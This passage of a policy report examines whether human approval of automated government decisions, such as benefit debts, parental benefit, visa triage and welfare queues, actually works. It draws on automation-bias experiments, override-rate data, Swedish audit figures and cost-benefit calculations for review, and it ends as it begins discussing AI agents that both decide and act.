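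### Do people follow wrong advice?

Psychologists first described automation bias in settings like aircraft cockpits. In a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants an automated aid that was reliable but not perfect. These participants made errors of omission, missing events that the aid failed to announce, and errors of commission, following its wrong recommendations when other instruments contradicted them. An official who approved Marta's false debt would be making an error of commission. The aid was far simpler than today's AI systems, so the result is now useful mainly as evidence about people.

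Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in public administration with three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Participants told that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it than those told that it came from a human expert.

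The second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result but also found *selective adherence*, a tendency to follow advice that fits a stereotype. With both kinds of adviser, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

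These experiments compared an algorithm with a human expert, so they show that people gave the algorithm no special authority, but not that people reject its mistakes. If an official accepts a false debt from an algorithm as readily as from a colleague, Marta still loses her 300 euros.

Officials' own opinions also affect which advice they accept. *‘Just like I thought’* tested how Dutch police officers responded to recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. This could help Marta if the official handling her case knows that employers often pay late, but an official who already suspects claimants of hiding earnings would find the false debt convincing.

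The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). One AI system discriminated, and another was programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias when they used the fair system, although their own biases still had some influence. Discrimination is hard to spot in a single application, just as a faulty rule is hard to spot in a single deduction.

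Some groups resist wrong advice better than others. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public followed an AI system's incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Both rates are low, which suggests that people don't accept whatever a machine tells them. However, the experiment didn't measure errors of omission, and neither group had an official's daily workload. We also can't attribute the difference to the cadets' training, because cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

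What matters most in an approval step is whether people intervene in the right cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when recommendations were least accurate. People may not improve with practice either. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which participants didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

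In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by psychologists, reports that people find it harder to tell right output from wrong as AI systems become more advanced, and that people working with AI rarely do better than the AI alone. Experiments from before about 2023 mostly used simple scores and classifiers, so their accuracy figures are out of date. The approving official's job has probably become harder since then, because errors are rarer in many tasks and a modern system can write a persuasive case for a wrong answer.

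### Where people lose their grip on the process

A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues is directly relevant to where the rule limits automation. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. It used the four stages defined by Parasuraman and colleagues, from acquiring information to implementing an action. A system counted as more automated if it covered a later stage or did more of the work within a stage.

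Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1. A positive tau means that the measure tends to rise as automation increases.

| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
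| Performance when it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helps while it works, but people cope worse when it fails. This contrast was sharpest in six experiments that moved from automating analysis to automating the choice of action. In those experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed.

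The most dangerous step therefore seems to come before the one the rule restricts. In Marta's case, it is the step from showing an official that two wage figures differ to proposing that Marta owes 300 euros. The rule lets a program make that proposal, or even record the debt, and requires an official only afterwards. By then, the official may understand the case less well than if she had worked out for herself what the mismatch meant. Onnasch and colleagues think actively choosing an action keeps people aware of what is going on.

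This is a reason to worry about the rule, but it doesn't prove the rule wrong. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with correlations of −0.82 and −1, so the figure of −0.90 rests on very little evidence. The analysis also grouped selecting an action with implementing it, so it can't show whether automating execution as well would do further damage. Onnasch and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in both selection and implementation where failures would be serious.

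The experiments also differ from an agency's work. Most of the participants were students, and the tasks included flying aircraft and monitoring industrial processes. The automation failed completely and the person had to take over manually, whereas Marta's official oversees a program that keeps running and gets one case wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning, who also study automation, doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system.

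### How often do officials refuse?

Outside the laboratory, officials using two government systems rarely disagreed with the results. In 2014, Polish job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile but did so in only about 0.6% of cases, according to ministry figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners will reoffend, and its estimates affect decisions about prison leave and parole. *La Vanguardia*, a newspaper, reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the system in about 3% of cases.

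We can't tell from an override rate alone whether officials are refusing the right cases, although these rates look like rubber-stamping. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 proposed debts are false, and two officials each review 1,000 proposals and refuse 20, an override rate of 2%. An official who refuses only false debts protects 20 people who owe nothing, while one who refuses proposals at random protects only one on average.

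Frequent refusals can do harm too. In several parts of the United States, judges often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them, according to research that Green reviews. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. *Human supervision, hybrid decisions* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, also warns that human intervention can worsen results, because some people accept every suggestion and others reject them on principle.

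Some of the best evidence for having an approver comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program scores reports of child abuse and neglect and staff decide which to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's permission. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they could read the allegations and weigh them against the score. The official in Marta's case has no comparable source of information, because neither database contains the fact that clears her.

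An official with little power to refuse can still change the overall result. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, study a public employment service in which policymakers choose an algorithm and caseworkers have the final say on each recommendation. They prove that policymakers who ignore caseworkers' changes can choose the wrong algorithm, even if caseworkers may change only a small fraction of recommendations.

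Even a few overrides can matter. Suppose an algorithm recommends 50 women and 50 men for training from a pool of 1,000 jobseekers, and caseworkers may change the recommendation for 2% of the pool, or 20 people. If they remove ten women and add ten men, the training places go to 40 women and 60 men. The caseworkers have changed a policy of equal shares while agreeing with the algorithm 98% of the time.

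Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest that policymakers could choose the algorithm that gives the best result under the worst overrides caseworkers are allowed to make. In symbols, they would choose the algorithm *A* that maximises

min *F*(*π*), over all *π* in Π(*A*),

where Π(*A*) is the set of outcomes that caseworkers could bring about with that algorithm, and *F* measures how well each outcome serves the policymakers' goals. This treats the caseworker as a possible source of error, while the rule about execution treats the official as a safeguard. An official can be either, depending on what she knows and what she is trying to achieve.

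### Why approving is easier than refusing

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) uses the history of imperial China to explain the approver's weakness. In 1380, the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister so that he could rule directly. The government produced far more paperwork than one person could handle, so a body called the Grand Secretariat developed to help. Its secretaries read each document and attached a slip with a proposed reply. Only the emperor had the right to approve the reply in vermilion ink or write a different one.

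The emperor formally kept all the power, but approving a reply took a stroke of the brush, while rejecting it meant studying the matter again and composing a new answer. According to an official history of the dynasty that Niu quotes, the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed. In effect, the secretaries who wrote the drafts had come to make the decisions. Niu argues that AI systems gain power over officials in the same way, and that fluent writing makes their drafts even easier to accept.

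The same imbalance exists at Marta's agency. The official can approve Marta's deduction with one click, but to refuse it, the official has to open two wage records, notice that the dates might matter, contact the employer and probably write an explanation for her manager. The system's output is usually right, so most of these investigations would find nothing wrong. Accepting the proposal without checking can therefore be a sensible use of a busy official's time, although it is bad for Marta.

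A heavy workload makes this worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as the strongest but slowest form of oversight, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many cases. The officer at Revenue NSW who faced a list of 7,386 people is an extreme example.

Whoever prepares the file decides what the approver sees. In Niu's example from the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs carried documents to the emperor and could choose which arrived first. If a report of famine arrived only after the emperor had approved a military campaign, it could not affect that decision. An AI system that searches thousands of records and shows an official the five most relevant has similar power, and the official can't tell what it left out. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the related point that a system can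 shift an official's attention and confidence while she remains responsible for the final decision.

Fear of blame can also discourage officials from refusing approval. Niu argues that an official who overrides a system and turns out to be wrong bears full responsibility, while one who follows it can point to the system's reputation. Reported reasons for the low override rate in Poland fit this account. They included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the program was objective.

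However, officials who follow the machine can still be blamed for its mistakes. Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match. According to Green, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but they had not chosen to use such an unreliable system.

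Fear of blame may explain why officials override recommendations so rarely in one place and so often in another. A judge who releases a defendant can face public anger if that person commits a crime, whereas a needless detention attracts little attention. Overriding a recommendation to release someone may therefore feel safer than following it. In a benefit agency under pressure to recover money, approving the debt is usually the safer choice.

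Niu's historical comparison is useful, but it doesn't show how often officials give in to drafts. Niu's statistics don't show this either, because they include no data on approvals. Studying ten wealthy democracies from 2016 to 2024, Niu found that after a government put more services online, its country was less likely to have any publicly recorded AI failure in a given year. Where failures were recorded, their number relative to population had no clear link with online services. Niu acknowledges that the governments with more services online may simply have been safer.

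Ming history also partly supports the case for approval. Emperors often left the vermilion brush to palace eunuchs, some of whom became extremely powerful. Eunuchs also ran a secret police force, so they didn't depend on the secretaries for information. The right to approve gave a great deal of power to people who had their own sources and were willing to say no.

### What could make approval effective?

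Defenders of the rule can reply that most of this evidence concerns badly designed approval steps. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that effective overseers need enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own conduct and intentions that suit the role. An official who can refuse but can't investigate has only some of these. Agencies could give officials independent evidence, enough time and real authority to refuse, then monitor how they use that authority. The evidence is much stronger for some of these measures than for others.

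| Measure | How far people have tested it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The official forms a view before seeing the proposal | Laboratory experiments | Can improve decisions |
| Explanations of the system's output | Many experiments, including one with Dutch police | Often no benefit; some explanations increase trust in wrong output |
| Training and instructions to verify | Experiments | Reduce automation bias but don't eliminate it |
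| Authority to refuse | Use in courts and agencies | Often harmful among US judges; useful in Allegheny County |
| Evidence from outside the system | Indirectly, in Allegheny County | Staff resisted many wrong scores |
| Compulsory delays and written reasons for approval | Mainly proposals | Unknown |
| Monitoring of override rates | Mainly a proposal as a safeguard | Hard to interpret without knowing which cases were wrong |

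Asking officials to form a view first is promising because it targets the stage where Onnasch and colleagues found the sharpest loss. Marta's agency could show the official the two wage figures and ask what might explain them before revealing the proposed debt. The official might think of late pay, but she would still have to contact someone to confirm it. The agency would also be giving her back part of the decision, so she would no longer be checking only the execution.

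Extra time probably helps only if officials can use it to find something out. Niu proposes compulsory delays for high-risk decisions, during which the official would have to request more evidence, inspect the sources or justify approval in writing. Niu also wants systems to record what they retrieve but leave out, so reviewers can look for patterns in the omissions. These ideas are plausible, but Niu doesn't test them.

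Written reasons could also correct an imbalance in many existing procedures. Some agencies require staff to justify an override or get a supervisor's permission, but require nothing when staff agree with the system. Michigan's consultants recommended a similar arrangement. Green says researchers still need to evaluate such requirements. Requiring a specific reason either way would at least stop making agreement the easier option. A tick box would not do this, because ticking it takes no more thought than approving.

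Monitoring is hard because the agency needs to know which proposals were wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the right answer can be unclear, especially when people disagree about what is fair. It concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision. This problem is serious in hiring or sentencing but smaller for benefit debts like Marta's, because an agency can fully investigate a random sample and find out who owed money.

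The agency could also plant false debts in the queue and count how many of them officials stop. Airport security services similarly add images of fictitious weapons to X-ray scans. If an official stops four of twenty planted debts, she is catching about 20% of that kind of error, whatever her override rate. The agency would have to block any planted debts that officials approve and check how often they refuse valid debts. The Parliament Magazine's article proposes mandatory tests of human oversight but doesn't show that they would improve later decisions.

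Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that people can actually oversee it, first in experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners. The agency would publish this evidence and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green found no policy that required such tests of people and algorithms together. If an algorithm needs frequent overrides to be acceptable, Green thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

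People outside the agency can also find problems that an approver would miss. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch city where caseworkers make the final decision on welfare claims with help from a program that applies the legal rules. In workshops, eight people from the city, its ombudsman service and civil society groups mapped how the arrangement worked. They identified hazards that remained even though a caseworker made the final decision, including wrongful denials of benefits and people's inability to contest them.

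Most of this research tests whether people can tell when a machine's conclusion is wrong. An official who authorises execution may also have to decide whether the agency should take all 300 euros from Marta in June, even if she really owed it, when she would then miss her rent. That is a judgement about hardship rather than a check of the program's arithmetic, and the program might make no proposal about hardship that could sway the official. People may well be better at this kind of judgement than at spotting errors, but the experiments described here don't test it. The official would also need to know about Marta's rent and savings, which the agency may never have asked about.

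## What does each stage gain in efficiency and lose in control?

Having an official approve decisions costs money and takes time, whether or not she catches errors. Removing her looks like an easy saving, and agencies have already made similar savings at the earlier stages of a case. The best measurements come from the Swedish National Audit Office's audit of automated decisions on parental benefit, income tax and learner driver's permits. None of the audited decisions involved AI. The office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) summarises the audit, and the full Swedish report, published under the office's Swedish name, Riksrevisionen, gives the detailed figures, mostly for 2019.

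### Gathering the data

The Swedish Tax Agency collects figures from employers and banks and fills in people's tax returns for them. Its online form won't accept a return with a wrong total or a missing figure. Much of the saving at this stage comes from preventing such errors, which officials would otherwise have to fix. The agency estimates that paper returns contain five times as many errors of this kind. In 2019, when 83% of people filed online, it still needed the equivalent of 340 full-time staff to deal with these errors and with notes that taxpayers had added.

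An official who collects payslips herself might notice that one covers two months, whereas a data match only passes on the total. Trelleborg, a Swedish town of about 45,000 people, went further than data matching and became the first municipality in the country to automate decisions on social assistance, a last-resort benefit. Agneta Ranerup and Helle Zinner Henriksen studied the town in *Digital discretion* (not the literature review of the same name). The software logs in to the case system as a caseworker would and copies in the figures from the online application. At first, the town asked for no proof of income or expenses and checked about one application in ten. In May 2019 it began to require some documents with new applications.

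A program that applies the rules perfectly can still make wrong decisions if its data is wrong. In 2016 the Swedish Social Insurance Agency checked 1,000 randomly chosen parental benefit cases by hand. It found errors in 10% of the cases and in 2% of all the days it had paid for. Parents had made the errors, some by accident and some on purpose. The agency has found no programming faults affecting the benefit.

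Errors are easiest to correct at this stage, as long as the person sees the data before anyone uses them. Swedish taxpayers can check their pre-filled returns, but Marta never saw the wage record that counted against her.

### Analysing the case

Automated analysis saves officials from reading routine files. In the parental benefit system, the software runs the standard checks and flags the points that need an officer's attention. The officer is supposed to deal only with those points. Some officers told the auditors they found it hard to trust the system, and they repeated part of its work. This reduces the saving, though it may also be the only independent check on those cases.

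The agency gives up control over which cases and facts get a person's attention. If the software wrongly treats a case as routine, nobody will notice unless the agency samples the routine cases too. The Swedish Transport Agency used to do this for learner's permits, but stopped in 2018 because the samples had never turned up an error. It now looks into a fully automated permit only when somebody suspects a mistake. That is understandable, but if a later change to the software introduces a fault, the agency will depend on complaints to find it. Riksrevisionen cites research in which only 20% of citizens knew that public bodies automate decisions, so many people wouldn't know to complain about a program.

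Once someone finds a fault, software is easier to correct than people, because the agency can change one rule and rerun every case faster than it can retrain hundreds of officers.

### Reaching the decision

The Social Insurance Agency began to automate parental benefit decisions in January 2014. Riksrevisionen gives these results:

| Measure | Around the start | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made with no officer involved | 28% (2014) | 56% (2019) |
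| Applicants who got a decision within 30 days | 88% (2013) | 94% (year to August 2019) |
| Cost per decision | 269 kronor | 197 kronor (2019) |
| Total administrative cost | | 23% lower in 2019 than in 2013 |
| Case officers | | 19% fewer than when automation began |

In 2019 cases took 8.3 days on average. The 56% that were fully automated took 3.1 days, so the other 44% must have taken about 15. We can't credit the software with the whole gap, because officers get the harder cases. Likewise, the cost per decision fell partly because the number of decisions grew.

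The auditors could attribute lower costs to automation in only one of the three processes, parental benefit. The cost of handling individuals' tax returns fell from 1.3 billion kronor in 2012 to 650 million in 2019, but the Tax Agency had automated those decisions in the 1980s, and the later fall came from moving staff to company returns and from changes in its accounts. For learner's permits, nobody had comparable figures from before automation. In a wider survey, ten of 13 agencies told the auditors that automation had saved them money. Other published figures are only forecasts. For example, Statens servicecenter, the Swedish government's service centre, estimated that automating more of its administrative services could free 34 to 68 full-time posts.

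The agency loses the judgement of an official who has considered the particular case, and it can also lose track of who is responsible. The Tax Agency's internal rules don't delegate responsibility for automated decisions to anyone, so the agency concluded that the director-general is formally responsible for all of them, roughly six million tax decisions a year. If a decision has not yet had any effect, the agency can correct it by withdrawing it.

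The auditors mainly criticised agencies for making the savings without building the checks that should have come with them. The Social Insurance Agency had planned extra manual checks on parental benefit since 2014 but had still not introduced them permanently six years later. In mid-2020 it also stopped including automated decisions in its regular internal checks. It intended to use targeted checks instead, but these had not started by October.

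### Carrying it out

Many systems make and execute a decision in a single step. Roehl and Crompvoets (2025) studied four Danish policy areas in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*. In three of them (illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuations), software handles 70–80% of decisions from start to finish. It makes the decision, notifies the person, usually by secure email, and updates the databases.

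The Danish and Swedish systems automate decision and execution together, so their figures don't show how much efficiency is lost by ruling out automated execution alone. Measuring that loss would require comparing these systems with one in which software makes the decision and an official releases it.

The saving probably depends on what the official was doing. The officer at Revenue NSW approved thousands of people in a single list, so replacing them with software would save very little. Replacing an official who opens every file would save far more, but would also remove a real check. An agency that saves a lot of money at this step has therefore given up more than a formality.

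Automated execution also lets an agency act far more often. Staff numbers had limited how many accounts Revenue NSW could reach, until automation removed that limit. The agency could not have issued more than a million garnishee orders a year if an official had had to consider each debtor.

Automation can also become hard to reverse. An agency that cuts staff because software does their work loses the people it would need to take over from the software. The Transport Agency no longer has enough officers to process its permits by hand, and long queues built up when its software slowed down in spring 2019.

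| Stage | What automation saves | What control it removes | How the agency can correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gathering | Collecting and copying figures, and fixing incomplete forms | An official's chance to question where a figure came from | Cheaply, if the person sees the data before anyone uses them |
| Analysis | Officers' time on routine files | The choice of which cases and facts get attention | By changing the rule and rerunning every case, once somebody notices the fault |
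| Decision | Days of waiting and part of the cost of each case | An official's judgement of the particular case | By withdrawing the decision, if it has had no effect yet |
| Execution: authorising | The cost of a real review, or almost nothing if the official only clicked | The last chance to prevent harm, and the limit that staff numbers place on volume | By refunding money, restoring the person's position and correcting copied records, which may be slow or impossible |
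| Execution: performing | Clerical work on payments and letters | Little, if the software does only what somebody authorised | By stopping the file before it leaves, or reversing the payment |

### When does a review pay for itself?

An invented example shows how the costs and benefits of an approval step compare. An agency decides 100,000 cases a year by computer and gets 2% of them, or 2,000, wrong. It considers having an official review every case before the decision takes effect. Each review takes ten minutes of the official's time at £40 an hour, which comes to £6.67 a case and about £667,000 a year.

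If the reviewers catch 30% of the errors, they stop 600, at a cost of £1,111 each. If they catch only 5%, they stop 100, at £6,667 each. People did poorly in many of the oversight experiments, so the agency shouldn't assume the higher rate without testing it.

The agency could also give its reviewers more time, so they can telephone an employer. Suppose half an hour per case lets them catch 80% of the errors. The agency could review every case at this pace, or only the 10,000 riskiest, which we suppose contain half of the errors.

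| Review | Errors caught | Total cost | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes on every case, catching 30% | 600 | £667,000 | £1,111 |
| Ten minutes on every case, catching 5% | 100 | £667,000 | £6,667 |
| Thirty minutes on every case, catching 80% | 1,600 | £2,000,000 | £1,250 |
| Thirty minutes on the 10,000 riskiest cases, catching 80% | 800 | £200,000 | £250 |

On these figures, careful review of selected cases is the best use of money, and a hurried review that catches little is the worst. Selective review still leaves 1,200 errors in place and requires the agency to know where its risks are.

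Whether any of these reviews is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. The expected benefit of reviewing a single case is *e* × *c* × *H*, where *e* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong decision, and *H* is the harm avoided by catching it.

There are three costs. Let *r* be the cost of the reviewer's time and *d* the cost of the delay. Reviewers also overturn some correct decisions. If they do this to a fraction *f* of correct cases, and each such mistake costs *W*, the expected cost is (1 − *e*) × *f* × *W*. Review pays when

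*e* × *c* × *H* > *r* + *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *W*.

This calculation adds two costs to the one about hearings under *Mathews v. Eldridge*. In the ten-minute review with a 30% catch rate, *e* × *c* is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. Counting only the reviewer's time, the harm avoided must exceed £6.67 ÷ 0.006, or about £1,111 per error. If delay also costs £1 per case and reviewers wrongly overturn 0.5% of correct decisions, at £200 each, the total cost per case rises to £8.65 and the harm must exceed about £1,441. At a 5% catch rate, it must exceed about £8,647.

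A wrong deduction of £300 that the agency refunds within a month probably does less harm than that. Wrongly stopping somebody's only income could easily do more, especially if they lose their home. So the calculation supports human approval for only some kinds of execution.

It also shows why agencies may review too little. The agency pays for the reviewer, while most of the harm from errors falls on people like Marta. *When Does Automation in Government Thrive or Flounder?* (Estevez, Janowski and Roseth, 2024) includes compensation for algorithmic errors among the possible costs of automation, but that compensation usually comes due long after the savings, as it did in Michigan.

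The formula leaves out the argument from responsibility. Anyone who thinks a person must choose to take Marta's money will want an official involved even if the review never saves as much as it costs.

### Which acts can software carry out by itself?

An agency gives up little control when it automates the execution of acts that benefit the person concerned, are easy to reverse or require no discretion. Each of these features removes one reason to involve an official but often leaves others in place.

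If a decision is favourable and correct, review only makes the person wait. If it is favourable and wrong, the government usually bears the loss, and can do so more easily than a claimant. The Swedish parental benefit system approves claims by itself but leaves every refusal, even a partial one, to an officer. The learner's permit system also grants permits by itself and leaves refusals to officers, though it dismisses applications that are still incomplete after a waiting period of up to a month.

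Agencies sometimes limit automation to positive decisions for practical reasons rather than on principle. A manager in Trelleborg told Ranerup and Henriksen that positive decisions were much easier to program, because there are many possible reasons for a refusal and the town has to justify each one. The software was already making some negative decisions, but caseworkers still handled the complicated ones. The Transport Agency believes a change in Swedish administrative law now allows it to automate refusals too. A limit that exists because refusals are hard to program may disappear as the software improves.

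Favourable acts can also harm other people. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) gives the example of a system that decides who gets a commercial pilot's licence. A licence benefits the applicant, but one granted by mistake endangers passengers. A mistaken payment can also become a debt. The 700-euro payment that Marta received for March was a favourable act, but two months later it became the basis for a claim against her.

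The distinction no longer holds when there isn't enough for everyone. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model that ranks households needing humanitarian aid and prepares a queue, under the rule that the system "may not reject anyone on its own". A person makes the final decision. The design therefore seems compatible with the rule against automated execution, even though Nowak wants the machine to execute while a person judges. So far, Nowak has trained the model only on an invented population.

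A household at the bottom of such a queue may get nothing, although nobody has rejected it. Nowak cites an aid programme in Togo that used mobile phone data to find the poorest households. In a rural evaluation, it missed 53% of those it should have reached. With a fixed budget, helping one household can mean not helping another, so a ban on automatic refusals protects nobody unless a person also checks who is at the bottom of the queue.

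A mistake does less harm when it can be reversed. An agency that dismisses an incomplete application does little damage if the person can apply again the next day. Even a small automatic deduction needs a clear notice and a simple way to object, so that the agency learns of its mistakes.

German law generally allows full automation only for acts that involve no discretion, because these leave the official no choice to make. Finland's test is similar. *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen*, an amendment to its Administrative Procedure Act, lets an authority decide a case without a person's approval if the case raises nothing that the authority's advance assessment has marked as needing individual attention. This gives a lot of power to whoever makes that assessment. The test also doesn't prevent errors of fact. Calculating Marta's debt took no discretion, but the program got it wrong because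 it had her wages in the wrong month.

Paying a fixed child benefit after a registry records a birth has all three features. Marta's deduction is not favourable to her, but stopping it would be. An agency could safely let software suspend collection when a letter comes back undelivered or somebody objects, and require an official to restart it. In Michigan, that rule would have protected Kristen Mendyk better than the notices did.

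### Canada's visitor visas

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), automates only part of the favourable decision. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, explains that the department has used the system since 2018, at first for applications from China and India. By 2022 it was extending the system to all visitor visa applications from abroad. An application goes through these steps:

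1. Software sorts the applications by complexity. Routine ones include those from certain people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years, according to another IRCC briefing from 2022.
2. The software automatically approves the *eligibility* of routine applicants, which means that they meet the requirements for a visitor visa.
3. An officer then checks whether each of these applicants is *admissible*, meaning that nothing else bars them from the country, and makes the final decision.
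4. Everyone else goes to an officer who assesses the whole application.

The system never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal. According to a government statement on openparliament.ca, only an officer can refuse an application, and the department uses similar tools for some applications by spouses and partners. This satisfies the rule about execution, since no visa takes effect until an officer has decided.

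*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found in the department's published impact assessment that officers don't learn the sorting rules or see the software's analysis. This deals with one cause of automation bias, though officers can presumably tell that a file without automatic approval was not routine. They can still reconsider an applicant's eligibility if they come across something that affects it.

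IRCC says the system shortens processing times and frees officers from clerical work. The objection is that it still affects people whose applications it doesn't approve, because they stay in the slower queue and can't find out why. The impact assessment rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system automates only positive findings. Das and colleagues argue that this overlooks the effects of waiting.

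Researchers collected more than 3,000 posts from Reddit forums about Canadian immigration, of which about 5% concerned visitor visas. One person reported that the official processing time had grown from about 210 days to more than 390. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents to be there for the birth in November, but IRCC had already refused them once. These posts show that delay can do serious harm, but not that the software caused it. People who post about their visas may also have had more trouble than most applicants.

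A fast lane can help or hurt the people outside it, depending on what the agency does with the time it saves. Suppose officers assess 1,000 applications a week and software takes over most of the work on 400 of them. If the agency keeps all its officers, the other 600 applicants should get faster and more careful decisions. If it cuts staff in proportion, they wait as long as before. If it moves officers to the fast lane to meet a target, they wait longer. An impact assessment would need to report waiting times and refusal rates for each lane and for applicants from each country.

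### Waiting for an approval

Defenders of the rule have to count delay among its drawbacks. Requiring approval before every payment would mostly delay people who are entitled to the money. In the hypothetical agency, 98,000 of the 100,000 decisions are correct. If all the decisions are benefit payments and the review adds a week, 98,000 people entitled to payment would wait a week longer for it.

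Some people waiting for a payment will borrow or miss a bill. If the average cost of the wait is £5 instead of £1, the ten-minute review is worth its cost only when the harm avoided exceeds about £2,108 per error, even at a 30% catch rate. Because these are payments, most errors would be overpayments, which the agency can often recover.

Delay usually helps a person facing a deduction, such as Marta, because she keeps her money while she waits. But someone with no other income needs a payment quickly, so Trelleborg's promise to decide social assistance applications within a few days matters a great deal.

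### Compared with what?

Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai think critics often hold software to a standard that officials don't meet. People get tired, forget things, favour evidence that fits what they already believe and treat similar cases differently. Decisions on US disability benefits, for example, vary markedly from one official to another. Coglianese and Lai therefore ask whether an automated system would do a particular task better than the existing human process, rather than perfectly.

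They would start with four conditions: enough money and expertise, a goal that the agency can state precisely, plenty of relevant data, and a good match between those data and the people the system will deal with. If a proposal meets them, the agency should compare three kinds of effects with the status quo:

- how accurately, quickly, cheaply and consistently the system does the task
- how it treats the people who use it or are subject to it, including any group that does worse than others
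- what it does to the rest of society

How much accuracy an agency should give up for a lower cost depends on the task. A few more misdirected letters may be acceptable if mail sorting becomes much cheaper, but the same trade would not be acceptable in safety checks on oil rigs.

Human delay also belongs in this comparison, because a slow human process can look safe when nobody counts the people waiting. In The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, Coglianese and Lai cite the US tax authority, which estimated in early 2022 that it still had a backlog of as many as 35 million returns and planned to hire up to 10,000 people to clear it.

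The test is fair, and it weakens any defence of the rule that assumes officials are careful. The old Dutch student grants office, with its biased officials, would probably do badly on it. But the test doesn't always favour machines. Michigan later reversed many of the fraud findings that had involved an investigator, and almost twice the share of those that the computer had made alone.

Agencies often lack the figures they would need to compare automation with the work of officials. The Social Insurance Agency doesn't know how long it took on average to process parental benefit before 2014. Staff at all three Swedish agencies believed that automation had made treatment more equal, but nobody had analysed whether it had. Ranerup and Henriksen didn't interview any applicants in Trelleborg or examine whether the decisions were fair. An agency that wants to pass Coglianese and Lai's test has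 to measure its officials' errors and delays before it replaces those officials.

For execution, too, the status quo is only one of the alternatives. An agency that already decides cases by computer could choose at random which decisions to carry out automatically and which to send to an official for release. To get real numbers for the formula, it could then fully investigate a sample from each group and count the errors, the days of delay and the correct decisions that officials overturned.

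## What changes when AI agents both decide and act?

MiDAS and the Swedish benefit systems followed a fixed process from data to payment, so an agency could have assigned an official to any step. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that receives a goal and tools such as a database search, an email account or a payment system. It chooses each step itself, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next one. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), describes this as a move from being able to "converse" to being able to "act".

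Suppose Marta's agency uses an agent to resolve wage mismatches. The agent opens her file, sees 400 euros declared and 1,000 reported, and emails her employer to ask when she did the work. The employer replies that 600 euros was February's pay. The agent finds the 600 euros in her February declaration and closes the case. The old matching program couldn't have done this, and an official with four hundred files a day wouldn't have had time.

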